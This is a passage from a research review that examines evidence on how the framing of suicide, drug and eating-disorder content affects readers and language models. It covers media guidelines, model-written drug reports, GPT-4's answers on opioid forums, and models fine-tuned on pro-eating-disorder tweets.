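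A later time-series study covered all of Austria and also measured changes in reporting. It estimated that the country had 81 fewer suicides per year after the guidelines appeared (confidence interval 13 to 149). The reduction was concentrated where the cooperating newspapers had the most readers. This is the best argument that the guidelines caused the reduction, because the effects of a new treatment or a stronger economy would not obviously be concentrated in the same places.

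The national estimate is still much less certain than the fall on the underground. Austria's suicide rate rose slowly until 1987 and then declined for many years. If anything else began to reduce suicides at about that time, a statistical model that tests for a change in 1987 will count its effect as part of the guidelines' effect. WHO also reports that suicides in Vienna as a whole fell by 20 per cent. Deaths on the underground can only have been a small part of the city's total, so most of that fall happened elsewhere. Restrained reporting may have helped to prevent those suicides too, or there may have been other causes.

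WHO and Tomandl and colleagues both reject the idea that the guidelines merely postponed deaths. If press reports only brought forward suicides that would have happened anyway, each rise should be followed by a matching dip, and studies have not found one.

Many of the people who evaluated the guidelines also helped write them. Gernot Sonneck, who worked on both early Vienna papers, co-wrote the current Austrian guideline. Thomas Niederkrotenthaler, who led much of the research WHO relies on, also co-led work on the WHO guidance. This overlap doesn't discredit the findings, but independent evaluations would be stronger evidence.

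The Vienna example is weak evidence for the advice on framing in particular. The newspapers agreed to stop reporting cases, so readers saw fewer accounts of suicide rather than the same accounts told more responsibly. The four studies in Domaradzki's review that found a protective effect have the same limitation, because they concern either guidelines or newspaper strikes, and a strike removes every story regardless of how it is framed.

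Tomandl and colleagues nevertheless oppose a ban on reporting, because it would make suicide a taboo subject and remove stories of coping along with the harmful ones. Shaw, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of media interventions on the quality and quantity of suicide media*, know of only one country, Guyana, that currently restricts reports of suicides. For a developer choosing training data, the nearest equivalent of the Vienna agreement would be to remove accounts of harm altogether. The agreement offers little guidance on what happens when someone rewrites those accounts instead.

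### A newer attempt in Germany

Arendt and colleagues tried to update the Vienna approach. In 2019 they invited 63 German newsrooms to online training built around a short video of an expert explaining responsible reporting. Twenty-two accepted. The researchers then coded 4,015 articles about suicide published between December 2018 and March 2020.

The number of articles that gave the method or place of a suicide fell by about half after each of two rounds of newsroom training. The training is unlikely to be the cause, because the number fell across the whole German press, and newsrooms that took the training did no better than those that declined it. Stories of coping did not become more common.

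The team did notice a difference in spikes, which were days when unusually many articles gave the method or place. The newsrooms that took part in the training accounted for 4 of 13 spikes before the first round and 4 of 19 afterwards. Arendt and colleagues report this as a significant reduction (p = 0.019), but one gets that value by comparing the 4 later spikes in these newsrooms with the 15 in newsrooms that declined the training. That comparison ignores that almost twice as many newsrooms declined as took part. The change from 4 in 13 to 4 in 19 could easily be chance.

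They also estimate that the training prevented 17 suicides in a year, but call the evidence tentative. The estimate comes from comparing the five federal states with participating local newspapers to the other eleven, over a period that ended when the pandemic began. In a second analysis in the same paper, the gap between the two regions widened by about 32 suicides a month, or nearly 390 a year. A modest training course can't plausibly account for that, so something else was probably widening the gap.

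### How far newspapers comply

Guidelines can't reduce imitation if journalists don't follow them. In the German sample, 35 per cent of articles gave the method, 40 per cent gave the place, and 51 per cent gave at least one. Only 3 per cent described someone who had come through a suicidal crisis, the kind of story with the best experimental support.

Bohanna and Wang reviewed earlier research and found that guidelines varied widely in their effect on reporting, and that few journalists knew of them, used them or thought highly of them. Guidelines worked better when the people writing them consulted journalists and trained them. *Changes in suicide reporting quality and deaths in Ontario* covers 988 articles from twelve Canadian publications and finds that reporting improved after the 2009 national guidelines. Arendt and colleagues cite two studies from elsewhere in which the improvement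 was partial or temporary. In the European study, front-page stories and sensational headlines became rarer, but journalists still gave methods and places. In the American study, headlines improved and then returned to their old level.

Elyospeh, Nobile and colleagues (2025), in *The role of generative artificial intelligence in evaluating adherence to responsible press*, compared 40 articles each in English, Hebrew and French from seven newspapers, including *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*. Two trained people rated each article on a checklist drawn from an earlier edition of the WHO guidance, giving a point for every breach. The average was 7 points, which the researchers describe as adherence of about 50 per cent. That figure assumes a maximum of 15 points, but they had dropped two items, on front-page placement and images. With a maximum of 13, adherence is 46 per cent.

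The percentage is a rough guide. An article loses a point if the person who died was a celebrity, which the journalist cannot control. The checklist has no item for stories of coping, and it gives every breach the same weight, although the evidence that naming a method does harm is much stronger than the evidence against, for example, hinting at a link with social status.

### Language models as raters

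Elyospeh and colleagues also gave the articles to two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, with the same checklist. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between articles:

ICC = variance between articles / (variance between articles + variance from disagreement between raters)

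If the raters always agree, the ICC is 1. If the scores depend entirely on who does the rating, it is 0.

When the researchers compared the average of the two models' scores with the human average, the variance between articles was about 1.54 and the variance from disagreement was about 0.71. The reliability of either set of scores alone is therefore 1.54 / (1.54 + 0.71) ≈ 0.69. The published figure is 0.81 because it describes the reliability of the human and model scores averaged together. Averaging two sets of scores halves the variance from disagreement, which gives 1.54 / (1.54 + 0.35) ≈ 0.81.

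GPT-4o alone had an ICC of 0.793 with the human average, or roughly 0.66 without the averaging. The two human raters had the same ICC with each other, so GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Claude 3 Opus reached 0.724. GPT-4o did best in Hebrew (0.90) and French (0.90) and worst in English (0.61), where the human raters were not native speakers.

This is good evidence that a model from 2024 could judge how many rules an article broke. It is weaker evidence that the model recognised framing, because the ICC compares total scores. If a person gave an article 7 points, one of them for glorifying the death, the model might miss the glorification, object to a description of the place instead, and still give the article 7.

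Seven of the thirteen items are mainly about whether something appears in the text, such as the method or advice on prevention. The other six are closer to framing, and cover myths, glorifying descriptions and simple explanations of a death. The researchers give item-by-item ratings for one Hebrew article. Claude 3 Opus did not flag that the article blamed a single cause, but GPT-4o and both human raters did. Both models marked the headline as mentioning suicide, and neither human rater did. One human rater missed information about prevention that the other rater and both models had marked.

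One article isn't enough to judge how well the models did on framing, and current models are far more capable than either of these. For sorting training documents by how they present harm, the useful figure would be a model's agreement on each framing item separately. Recognising a harmful framing in an article is also a different task from avoiding it in an answer to a distressed user.

### Personal posts and reports about drugs

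A journalist can choose which facts to print and what tone to take, but someone posting about their own crisis is often describing how things look to them that day. WHO therefore refers to separate guidelines for the internet. The best known are the #chatsafe guidelines from Orygen, an Australian organisation for young people's mental health, which are meant to help young people talk about suicide safely online. An American charity, Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, adapts the rules for the press into recommendations for bloggers.

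WHO cites no study of whether either set of guidelines changes what people post or how readers fare, and in 2023 it described research on online material about suicide as very limited. It does cite research on the posts themselves. In a Canadian study, there were fewer suicides when more people on Twitter wrote about coping with suicidal thoughts. People at risk often report feeling less alone when they use social media, particularly message boards that offer constructive help and don't treat suicide as normal. Case studies of other boards describe vulnerable people learning about methods there. These findings suggest that the content and framing of personal posts matter, but they aren't evidence that guidelines can improve those posts.

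The WHO guidance covers drugs only where they play a part in a suicide. In those cases, WHO asks journalists to leave out which drugs the person took, how much, in what combination and how they got them. Mindframe, an Australian programme that WHO mentions for its work with newsrooms on suicide, also advises journalists on alcohol and other drugs.

The research on suicide reporting can't replace a test of that advice. Researchers could evaluate the Vienna agreement because the authorities record deaths and the newspapers changed their behaviour on a known date, but nobody records each time a reader tries a drug after seeing an article about it. Also, a description of a suicide method has no protective use for a reader in crisis, whereas an account of a drug's unpleasant or dangerous effects might deter one reader and help another, who has already decided to take it, avoid injury.

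## Drug experience reports, their readers and their imitation by models

Erowid is a non-profit website on which people describe what happened when they took a drug. It has more than 42,000 reports in English on more than 800 drugs, according to *Trajectories of sentiment in 11,816 psychoactive narratives* (Friedman and Ballentine, 2023). Contributors are anonymous and unpaid, and Erowid's reviewers select reports for quality, credibility and a focus on effects. Most contributors have presumably never seen the advice newsrooms get on writing about drugs.

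Friedman and Ballentine analysed 11,816 of these reports, covering 52 drugs. About a quarter of the writers gave their age, and those who did tended to be young. Cannabis, LSD and MDMA account for 31 per cent of the sample, and five opioids for 6 per cent. There are 1,177 reports on LSD but only 48 on sertraline, an antidepressant that millions of people take every day. People probably write when something memorable has happened, so the collection contains far more unusual experiences than ordinary ones.

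To measure tone, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on 58,000 Reddit posts that people had labelled with 28 emotions. They then applied it to each report passage by passage to track how each emotion changed from beginning to end. To check the model, Ballentine, a psychiatrist, labelled 393 emotions in 256 excerpts. The model ranked his label first in 42 per cent of cases and among its top five in 73 per cent, compared with about 4 and 18 per cent for random guessing. This is accurate enough for averages over hundreds of reports, but not for judging a single one.

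Reports on MDMA and psychedelics were the most positive, those on opioids were in the middle, and those on antidepressants and antipsychotics were the most negative. This order doesn't show which drugs help people. People who take antidepressants were usually unhappy to begin with, and Friedman and Ballentine warn against reading the negative tone as a sign that these medicines fail. Pretraining doesn't correct for this, so a model that learned these associations would predict more positive language about MDMA than about sertraline.

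The tone also changes within a report. Sadness gradually increases in accounts of cocaine and methamphetamine, while in accounts of antidepressants it starts much higher and declines. Optimism rises steeply at the end, whatever the drug. A hopeful ending isn't necessarily a recommendation, since someone may be hopeful because they have just given up cocaine. The study's 28 emotion labels don't cover whether the writer advises other people to take the drug, so they measure only part of the framing.

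A separate analysis of word use found one main contrast across the collection. Reports on psychedelics typically used words about colour, beauty and the universe, while reports on stimulants and the opioid oxycodone typically used words about pain, addiction, sleep, work and anxiety. Training data from Erowid would therefore contain many attitudes to drugs, and a model would have to learn which kind of writer holds each one.

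The reports may misidentify the drugs they describe. Bryan Roth, a pharmacologist at the University of North Carolina, told Popular Science that Erowid doesn't verify the chemical make-up of the drugs people describe, and that street drugs often aren't what the buyer thought. He was criticising an earlier study, but the objection applies to any use of the collection. A model could repeat a report accurately, without expressing approval, and still attribute the effects of one substance to another.

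### Drug forums

Erowid reports are finished stories, whereas many posts on drug forums are questions. In *Decoding the Narratives*, Bouzoubaa, Aghakhani and colleagues (2024) collected 267,748 posts from four Reddit forums about opioids, benzodiazepines, stimulants and cocaine, and labelled 500 of them by hand. The writer mainly wanted advice in 331 of the labelled posts, or about two thirds, and mainly shared an experience in 167.

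The two-thirds figure is uncertain. The annotators discussed every disagreement over the first 100 posts until they settled it, and labelled 51 of those posts as requests for advice. They gave the same label to 280 of the remaining 400, or 70%. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, so they may have applied the labels differently in the two batches, and the true share could be closer to half.

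Half of the 500 posts discussed a drug's effects, and slightly more discussed ways of taking it. Safety came up in 16 per cent, withdrawal in 10 per cent and overdose in under 2 per cent. These numbers are rough because the annotators never reached substantial agreement on the more detailed topics. About three in ten posts described dependence, but only 14 of the 500 described recovery. People in recovery who write on Reddit mostly use their own forums, so the balance between use and recovery in a training collection depends heavily on which forums the developer includes.

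Bouzoubaa and colleagues then had GPT-4 label another 1,000 posts and counted different types of words in all 1,500. Posts sharing an experience used positive words about 1.7 times as often as posts asking for advice. Among posts about effects, safety and combining drugs, those asking for advice used about three times as many words for illness as those sharing an experience. Questions about safety and combining drugs also used more words for risk, which the researchers interpret as a concern with avoiding harm. So on these forums, the favourable accounts and the worried questions often come from different people.

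The form of these exchanges may matter as much as their tone. In the work on harmful personas discussed earlier, Vetter and colleagues found that question-and-answer pairs changed a model's behaviour more reliably than stories did. A forum thread resembles such a pair, because a stranger asks a question and someone with experience replies. Laud, Kacha-Ochana and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Online Questions Related to Opioid Use Disorder on Reddit*, found that people asked about treatment, side effects, withdrawal, pain and drug testing, among other things. A chatbot user could easily ask the same questions. If forum text makes the Assistant more favourable to drugs, replies to these kinds of questions seem a more likely cause than Erowid's monologues.

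### What portrayals of drug use do to people

Some of the best evidence on whether portrayals of drug use encourage it concerns smoking in films. In *Effect of viewing smoking in movies on adolescent smoking initiation* (2003), Dalton, Sargent and colleagues recruited pupils aged 10 to 14 in New Hampshire and Vermont who had never smoked. Each pupil ticked the films they had seen on a list of 50, drawn at random from 601 popular releases in which the researchers had counted occurrences of smoking. One to two years later, the team followed up with 2,603 of them.

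By then, 17 per cent of the quarter who had seen the most smoking in films had tried it, compared with 3 per cent of the quarter who had seen the least. Children who see more smoking in films also differ in other ways, such as how many of their friends smoke and how closely their parents supervise them. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the most exposed pupils were 2.7 times as likely to have tried smoking as the least exposed (confidence interval 1.7 to 4.3). The adjustment removed about half of the original gap, and unmeasured factors might explain more of it.

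The US Surgeon General's 2012 report, *Preventing Tobacco Use Among Youth and Young Adults*, nevertheless concluded that smoking in films causes young people to start smoking. That seems right, because studies with different designs agree and the risk increases with exposure. Films may not need to present smoking favourably to have this effect. *Movie Character Smoking and Adolescent Smoking* (Tanski, Stoolmiller and colleagues, 2009) followed a national sample of American adolescents for two years and separated smoking by heroes, villains and characters in between. Exposure to smoking by each kind of character independently predicted who would start. However, villains can be glamorous, so a film can make smoking look attractive even if its plot disapproves of the character who smokes.

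Even messages meant to discourage drug use can fail. Between 1998 and 2004, the US Congress gave the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign nearly a billion dollars, much of it for advertisements against marijuana. Hornik, Jacobsohn and colleagues (2008) evaluated the campaign in *Effects of the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign on Youths*. They interviewed young people at home in four rounds, starting with 8,117 and ending with 5,126, and compared those who remembered seeing more advertisements with those who remembered fewer.

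Most of their analyses found no effect. In one comparison, young people who had seen more advertisements by the third round were more likely to have started using marijuana by the fourth. The association had a gamma of 0.11 (confidence interval 0.00 to 0.22), which means that in pairs of people who differed in both exposure and outcome, the more exposed person was the one who had started about 55 per cent of the time. With no association, the figure would be 50 per cent.

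This weak association, found among many tests, is thin evidence that the campaign did harm. There is much better evidence that it failed to help. Nearly everyone had seen some of the advertisements, so the researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, but a campaign this large should have shown some sign of a benefit. Hornik and colleagues suggest that frequent warnings may have made teenagers think drug use was common among their peers.

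The psychologist Robert Cialdini tested a similar idea in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors steal pieces of fossilised wood. In the experiment, described in *Crafting Normative Messages to Protect the Environment* (2003), his team put marked pieces of wood beside the paths and alternated the signs at the entrance over five weekends. One sign deplored that many past visitors had taken wood and so changed the forest. Another asked people not to take any. Visitors stole 7.92 per cent of the marked pieces when the first sign was up and 1.67 per cent when the second was. *Yes!* (2008), a popular book he wrote with Noah Goldstein and Steve Martin, gives the theft rate with no sign as 2.92 per cent.

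The number of stolen pieces was probably small, since the three percentages match 19, 4 and 7 out of 240. One visitor could have taken several. The signs also had different pictures, with three thieves on the first and a single thief behind a red bar on the second. The result is still a clear example of a message whose content undermines its framing. Cialdini's explanation is that people follow what others do (a descriptive norm) as well as what others approve of (an injunctive norm). The first sign expressed disapproval of stealing but also presented it as normal.

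This could explain why suicide rates in the Austrian study tended to rise after articles that referred to a suicide epidemic. It also suggests a risk for chatbots. An Assistant that tells a teenager "a lot of people your age try this, and many regret it" hasn't endorsed the drug, but the teenager may mainly remember that a lot of people their age try it. Taking a drug is a much bigger decision than picking up a stone, so the park result is a poor guide to how large this effect would be.

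### Models asked to write drug reports

Language models can write convincing drug reports when asked. *Can LLMs Get High?* (2026) compares 3,000 accounts written by five models with 1,085 human reports from Erowid. The models ranged from Falcon 40B and Llama 2, which are several years old, to Gemini 2.5 and ChatGPT-5. Each model responded to a neutral prompt and to prompts for five psychedelics. The drug prompts essentially asked the model to play a person who had taken the drug, according to Marijuana Moment's *AI Models Like ChatGPT Can Generate ‘Convincingly Realistic’ Psychedelic Experiences*.

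The researchers measured how close the accounts were to human ones with Sentence-BERT, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The usual way to compare two such vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two vectors that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and unrelated ones have a similarity near 0. The average similarity to human reports was 0.156 under the neutral prompt and 0.548 under the drug prompts. Part of the increase presumably comes from the change of subject, since any text about a psychedelic is closer to Erowid than a text about something else. The measure is also a poor test of attitude, because two accounts of the same evening, one wonderful throughout and one ending in regret, would share most of their vocabulary and probably get similar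 scores.

The second measure was the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which psychologists use to ask people about feelings of unity, positive mood, the loss of time and space, and the sense that words can't describe what happened. The models' average rose from 0.046 to 0.748. These figures appear to be shares of the maximum score. If so, they are roughly comparable to scores from studies of people. In the laboratory study *Alterations of consciousness and mystical-type experiences after acute LSD in humans*, volunteers scored below 5 per cent after a placebo, about the same as the models under a neutral prompt.

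*Comparison of psychedelic and near-death or other non-ordinary experiences* surveyed 2,259 people whose attitudes to death had changed after a psychedelic experience. Their average score was 0.76, similar to the models' score under the drug prompts. Of those surveyed, 55 per cent met the questionnaire's criteria for a complete mystical experience, compared with only two of the 16 volunteers who took LSD in the laboratory. The models thus seem to have described the kind of trip people remember for life rather than a typical one. Their accounts of all five drugs were also about equally mystical, although the wording differed from drug to drug. In the human reports that Friedman and Ballentine analysed, mystical language was much more prominent for some psychedelics, especially DMT, than for others.

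None of this is endorsement, because the researchers had asked the models to write as a narrator, as in the two-voice example's request for a first-person account. To test for endorsement, the researchers would have had to ask the models to say, as themselves, whether someone should take the drug.

The experiment also can't show where the models learned to write this way. Their writing could resemble Erowid's reports without having been learned from them, because people have written in this genre at least since Aldous Huxley's *The Doors of Perception* (1954), and it also appears in novels, memoirs and journalism. Showing that the reports were responsible would require training two otherwise identical models, one with the reports and one without. If only the first wrote like an Erowid contributor, the reports would explain the imitation. If the first also recommended drugs more often than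 the second when answering as the Assistant, the reports would explain endorsement too.

A prompt of this kind can affect more than the story. In *LLMs on Drugs* (2025), a model did worse on a reasoning test after being told it was on a drug, largely because it stopped giving its answers in the required format. This looks more like an effect of the character's way of speaking than of damaged reasoning. *Can LLMs Get High?* raises a concern about users who consult a chatbot during a trip, some of whom may be frightened or delusional. A model that starts to sound the same way could make their state worse, even without recommending anything.

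### GPT-4's answers on opioid forums

A model can also write for a drug forum without adopting the forum's outlook. In *Exposure to Content Written by Large Language Models Can Reduce Stigma*, Mittal, Shah and colleagues (2025) took 112 questions about opioid addiction from Reddit, each with its top-voted reply, and had GPT-4 answer the same questions. They prompted it to write as a Reddit user who often answers posts about opioid use disorder, and named the forum in the prompt.

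The published examples show the difference in framing. Someone taking buprenorphine, a standard treatment for opioid addiction, worried that they had swapped one addiction for another. The writer of the top-voted reply agreed, but called the new addiction an angel compared with the old one and reported being employable and having money in the bank. GPT-4 rejected the premise, writing that the treatment manages the disorder more safely and that physical dependence is not the same as addiction. On a heroin forum, someone asked why people start and continue using the drug. The human reply described loving it from the first time and now taking it for chronic pain. GPT-4 praised the question as a step towards self-awareness and wrote that it used the forum to look for ways to make healthier choices.

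The second answer is very unlike the forum. GPT-4 had presumably trained on many posts by people who use heroin, and it was instructed to write as a member of a community that discusses the drug, but it still sounded like a counsellor. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it described a person who looks for health information and gives advice, and never mentioned that this person used opioids. A prompt describing a heroin user could well have produced a different voice.

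Mittal and colleagues also measured how the two sets of answers affected readers. They randomly assigned 2,141 Americans to read eight questions with GPT-4's answers, the same questions with the human answers, or nothing. Everyone rated, before and afterwards, their agreement with statements about addiction on a five-point scale. The table gives the average change, and positive numbers mean less stigma.

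| Attitude towards | GPT-4's answers | Human answers | Nothing to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication for opioid addiction | +0.25 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| People with the addiction | +0.06 | −0.11 | +0.02 |
| The addiction itself, including the chance of recovery | −0.23 | −0.44 | −0.16 |

GPT-4's answers improved attitudes to medication by half a standard deviation more than the human answers did. They left readers slightly more negative about the addiction itself than reading nothing did, but the human answers had a much larger negative effect. A smaller trial, in which 107 people read new answers every day for two weeks, also found a benefit for attitudes to medication but no clear difference between the groups on the other two attitudes.

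These results are better evidence about framing than most studies of news coverage, because every reader saw the same questions and the source of the answers was assigned at random. They still don't isolate framing, because GPT-4 also changed the content, leaving out personal histories and adding medical claims. *Online Myths on Opioid Use Disorder* (Mittal, Jung and colleagues, 2025) found that all five myths it studied were more common in human answers than in a model's. Human answers that promoted a myth tended to sound trustworthy and authoritative. A model that picked up both the forums' claims and their confident tone would be worse than one that picked up only one of them, but GPT-4 appears to have picked up neither to the same degree.

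### Cheerful accounts of depression

In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) asked GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Mixtral to imagine being a person with a disability and to write a social media post introducing themselves. One of the six versions of the prompt specified depression, and the others specified autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy and disability in general. Each model wrote 360 posts, 60 of them about depression. For comparison, the researchers collected about 1,250 posts by real people from six Reddit forums, including 204 from a forum on depression.

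Depending on the model, between 96 and nearly 100 per cent of the generated posts had a positive tone, while 53 per cent of the human posts had a negative one. A program the researchers used to detect signs of depression in text found moderate or severe signs in 47 per cent of the human posts, 15 of Gemini's 360, one of Mixtral's and none of GPT-4o mini's.

These percentages combine all six versions of the prompt, but they still set a minimum for how many depression posts showed no signs. Even if all 15 of Gemini's flagged posts came from the 60 in which it played a person with depression, the other 45 showed none. For Mixtral the minimum is 59 of 60, and for GPT-4o mini it is all 60. The models did mention symptoms. One Mixtral post described days when getting out of bed was hard, then moved on to self-care and the strength of the human spirit, and ended by telling readers they were not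 alone. Bombieri and colleagues describe the models' usual plot as a challenge that leads to growth and then acceptance. Many of the human posts had no such resolution.

Part of the gap comes from comparing different kinds of post. A post introducing its writer is usually more cheerful than one on a support forum, where people often go because they are having a bad day. The tone measure counts positive and negative words, so an encouraging final paragraph can outweigh an honest description of despair. But neither point explains why GPT-4o mini, when playing someone with depression, never wrote a post with detectable signs of it.

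Bombieri and colleagues think the likely cause is post-training, in which developers reward models for avoiding harmful or upsetting text. This is plausible, especially because the models were almost as consistently positive when they played an ordinary person with no stated disability. The study didn't include base models, which would have tested the explanation directly. Post-training would be the obvious cause if a base model continued the opening of a post by someone with depression as bleakly as a real writer, and the chat version of the same model did not.

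The same preference for inspiring stories could have produced both the models' convincing reports about psychedelics and their cheerful posts about depression, which seem less true to life. A psychedelic report can be both convincing and uplifting, and positive mood is one of the things the mystical-experience questionnaire measures. A good test would be to ask models for accounts of bad trips, or of a year of cocaine use, and see whether the sadness builds towards the end as it does on Erowid.

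The preference for uplifting stories would also affect the three uses of harmful accounts differently. A model's summaries of such accounts would be less accurate because they would tend to omit the bleak parts, and characters who suffer in its fiction would be less believable. When the Assistant gives advice, the preference could either protect users or mislead them. Trials of survivors' stories suggest that a hopeful account of recovery may help someone in a crisis, but a hopeful account of taking a drug may leave out the consequences that would have put the reader off.

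## Models trained on posts from eating-disorder communities

The studies of drug reports tested models that were already trained, so they couldn't show which training texts had shaped the answers. Chu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*, trained copies of one model, each on posts from a different community, and compared the results. One community promotes eating disorders, and another attacks it for doing so.

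The researchers wanted to find online communities whose members are at risk of an eating disorder. Screening the members would be impractical and possibly unethical, so they built models to answer on the communities' behalf and screened the models instead. They therefore wanted each model to take on the outlook of the people in its training data, which a chatbot developer would want to avoid.

### From tweets to six models

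Chu and colleagues searched Twitter for terms related to eating disorders, dieting and body image, and collected 2.6 million tweets that 557,000 users posted between October 2022 and March 2023. They linked users who had retweeted each other, then used a program to find clusters of users with many such links. GPT-4 summarised a sample of posts from each large cluster. The researchers used these summaries to sort the clusters into six communities: pro-eating-disorder, anti-eating-disorder, keto and diet, weight-loss drugs, body image, and healthy lifestyle.

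Sorting by keyword would have failed to distinguish the first two, because both use the same nickname for the part of Twitter that discusses eating disorders. One identifies with it, while the other calls for its abolition.

The team trained only on original posts, not retweets or replies, and used up to 10,000 per community. The pro-eating-disorder community supplied the full 10,000 and the critics only 2,900. Each post became the answer to a short instruction such as "What would you tweet?" To keep the models able to do other tasks, the team added the same 52,000 general instructions and answers to each community's posts. It then fine-tuned a Llama-3 model on each mixture. Posts made up about 16 per cent of the pro-eating-disorder model's examples and 5 per cent of the critics' model's.

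### Did the models sound like the communities?

Each fine-tuned model wrote 10,800 tweets on 27 topics related to eating disorders and body image. For comparison, the researchers showed an ordinary Llama-3 model 250 posts from a community and asked it to write like a member. They also trained a program to identify which community a post came from. It was right for 74 per cent of real posts, 75 per cent of the fine-tuned models' posts and 59 per cent of the comparison model's. Random guessing would be right about 17 per cent of the time.

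The fine-tuned models' posts were also closer in meaning to real ones for all six communities. An expert on eating disorders in social media compared 300 pairs of generated tweets and chose the fine-tuned model's tweet as the better match in 225. Few of the training posts named any of the 27 topics, so the models were probably not just repeating their training data.

The check on harm is much weaker. Two experts read 360 tweets, some real and some generated, and marked those that promoted or glorified unhealthy dieting or treated bodies as objects. Their agreement on whether a tweet was harmful had a Cohen's kappa of 0.384, where

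kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They therefore achieved only 38 per cent of the possible agreement beyond chance. They put just 34 of the 360 tweets in the same category of harm, about two per community from each of the three sources. This check comes closest to measuring endorsement, but 34 tweets are too few to show whether the models reproduced each community's level of harm.

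### The screening scores

The models then took the Stanford-Washington University Eating Disorder Screener, a questionnaire designed for people. Each model answered every question 50 times, and its most common answer was used as its response. Five of the questions produce a score from 0 to 100 for concern about weight and shape.

The pro-eating-disorder model scored 45.0 and the keto and diet model 33.3. The weight-loss drug model scored 16.7, the body image model scored 15.0, and the models for healthy lifestyle and for critics of eating-disorder Twitter scored 13.3 each.

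The score is the average of the five answers, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Spacing the possible answers equally on that scale reproduces the published scores and shows where the gap between the two opposed communities comes from.

| Question | Pro-eating-disorder model | Critics' model |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about weight and shape, compared with other people | 25 | 0 |
| Fear of gaining weight | 50 | 50 |
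| How recently on a diet | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Importance of weight compared with other things in life | 66.7 | 0 |
| How often they feel fat | 50 | 0 |
| **Average** | **45.0** | **13.3** |

The question about the importance of weight accounts for about two fifths of the 32-point gap. Both models' answers indicated a moderate fear of gaining weight. The pro-eating-disorder model's answers also indicated slightly less worry about weight and shape than other people have, which is surprising given the posts it was trained on. One step on one question moves the average by roughly 3 to 7 points, so the differences among the four low scores mean very little. The 32-point gap is more convincing because four of the five answers differ in the same direction.

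Chu and colleagues also report whether each model showed three signs of risk. The pro-eating-disorder and keto models showed all three, and the critics' model showed none. These yes-or-no results are less reliable than the scores. The critics' model expressed a moderate fear of gaining weight, which should have counted as a sign of risk under the stated rule. The keto, body-image and healthy-lifestyle models have identical published answers about weight-control behaviour, but Chu and colleagues counted only the keto model as showing that sign.

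### The same subject with the opposite stance

The critics also write about eating disorders, but the model trained on their posts scored the same as a model trained on posts about healthy living. This suggests that training on the subject is not enough to raise a model's score, and that the models learned each community's attitude as well as its subject.

The critics' model had fewer than a third as many posts to learn from, so its training may have been too light to have much effect. But the number of posts can't be the whole explanation, because the healthy-lifestyle and weight-loss-drug models each had 10,000 and also scored low. Even so, 10,000 posts by critics might have raised the score. Disapproval in a text doesn't always prevent a model from learning the content, since in another experiment models learned from examples marked "do not use".

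More seriously, the two communities differ in subject as well as stance. Members of the first write about their own bodies and wishes, while the critics write mostly about other people's behaviour. A model trained on the critics may report little concern about its weight because its training data contains few first-person accounts of that concern. A better comparison would use posts by people with eating disorders who regret what the illness has done to them, but none of the six communities is made up of such people. Another experiment comes closer to isolating attitude by training models on reactions to everyday events, written from the perspective of a single belief.

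No untrained model took the questionnaire either, so we can't tell how far the pro-eating-disorder posts raised the score or whether the critics' posts lowered it. Four of the six models scored between 13 and 17, so the starting score may have been in that range, but this is a guess. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives some independent support for the idea that attitudes carry over to questionnaires. Its models trained on depressive choices were more likely than those trained on healthy choices to pick depressive answers on an inventory outside their training.

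### Who was answering?

The questionnaire prompt gave the question and asked for a letter or a number, without asking the models to answer as members of a community. The attitude had therefore spread from writing tweets to a different task. In the two-voice formula, the narrator may have become more likely to answer an ordinary question, or the Assistant's own answers may have changed. Asking each model to answer as a clinician would have helped distinguish these explanations.

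Neither explanation amounts to endorsement. Training taught the models to answer questions like "What's on your mind to tweet?" in a community member's words, and the questionnaire also contains questions about "you". A model could learn to describe itself as a member would and still give sensible advice to someone who asks whether to start a diet. Similarly, a person terrified of gaining weight may tell a friend to eat properly. Chu and colleagues never asked their models for advice as an ordinary Assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether the 52,000 general examples preserved the Assistant's usual way of answering.

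Leaving out replies also removed the posts that most resemble an Assistant's answers. Chandra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning with Lived Experience*, trained small models on summaries of Reddit replies to people seeking mental-health support. In two general-purpose models, the share of recommendations that matched the forums' advice rose from about 30 per cent to nearly 50. The study shows that training on a community's replies can change the advice a model gives, but it measured agreement with the forums rather than harm, and the forums weren't about eating disorders.

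### Where the posts come from

A developer's choice of websites affects which attitudes to eating disorders appear in a model's training data. Lerman, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?*, compared the same Twitter collection with posts from Reddit and TikTok. On Twitter, which moderated least, users who promoted eating disorders formed a cluster and mostly retweeted one another. On Reddit and TikTok, posts about eating disorders were more often about recovery and more closely connected to mainstream subjects. The researchers had no evidence that joining the Twitter conversations makes people ill, but argued that these communities do harm by normalising disordered eating and perhaps delaying recovery.

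Original posts in both the pro- and anti-eating-disorder communities contained more sadness, fear, anger and disgust than posts in most other communities, while the replies contained more joy and love. Lerman and colleagues interpret this as emotional support. In training data, a loving reply to someone pursuing a harmful goal could be an example of kindly worded endorsement, and its warmth would make it hard for a filter to catch.

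In both studies, the critics' posts scored high for toxicity because they contain swearing and insults. A developer who filtered out the most toxic posts would lose many objections to eating disorders and keep gentler posts that promote them.

### Eating-disorder questions put to general-purpose models

Ordinary chat models were trained on an unknown mixture of this material. *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how three such models respond to people who may have an eating disorder. All three were small open models from 2024, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they are a poor guide to the best current systems. Unlike Chu's models, they answered as the Assistant.

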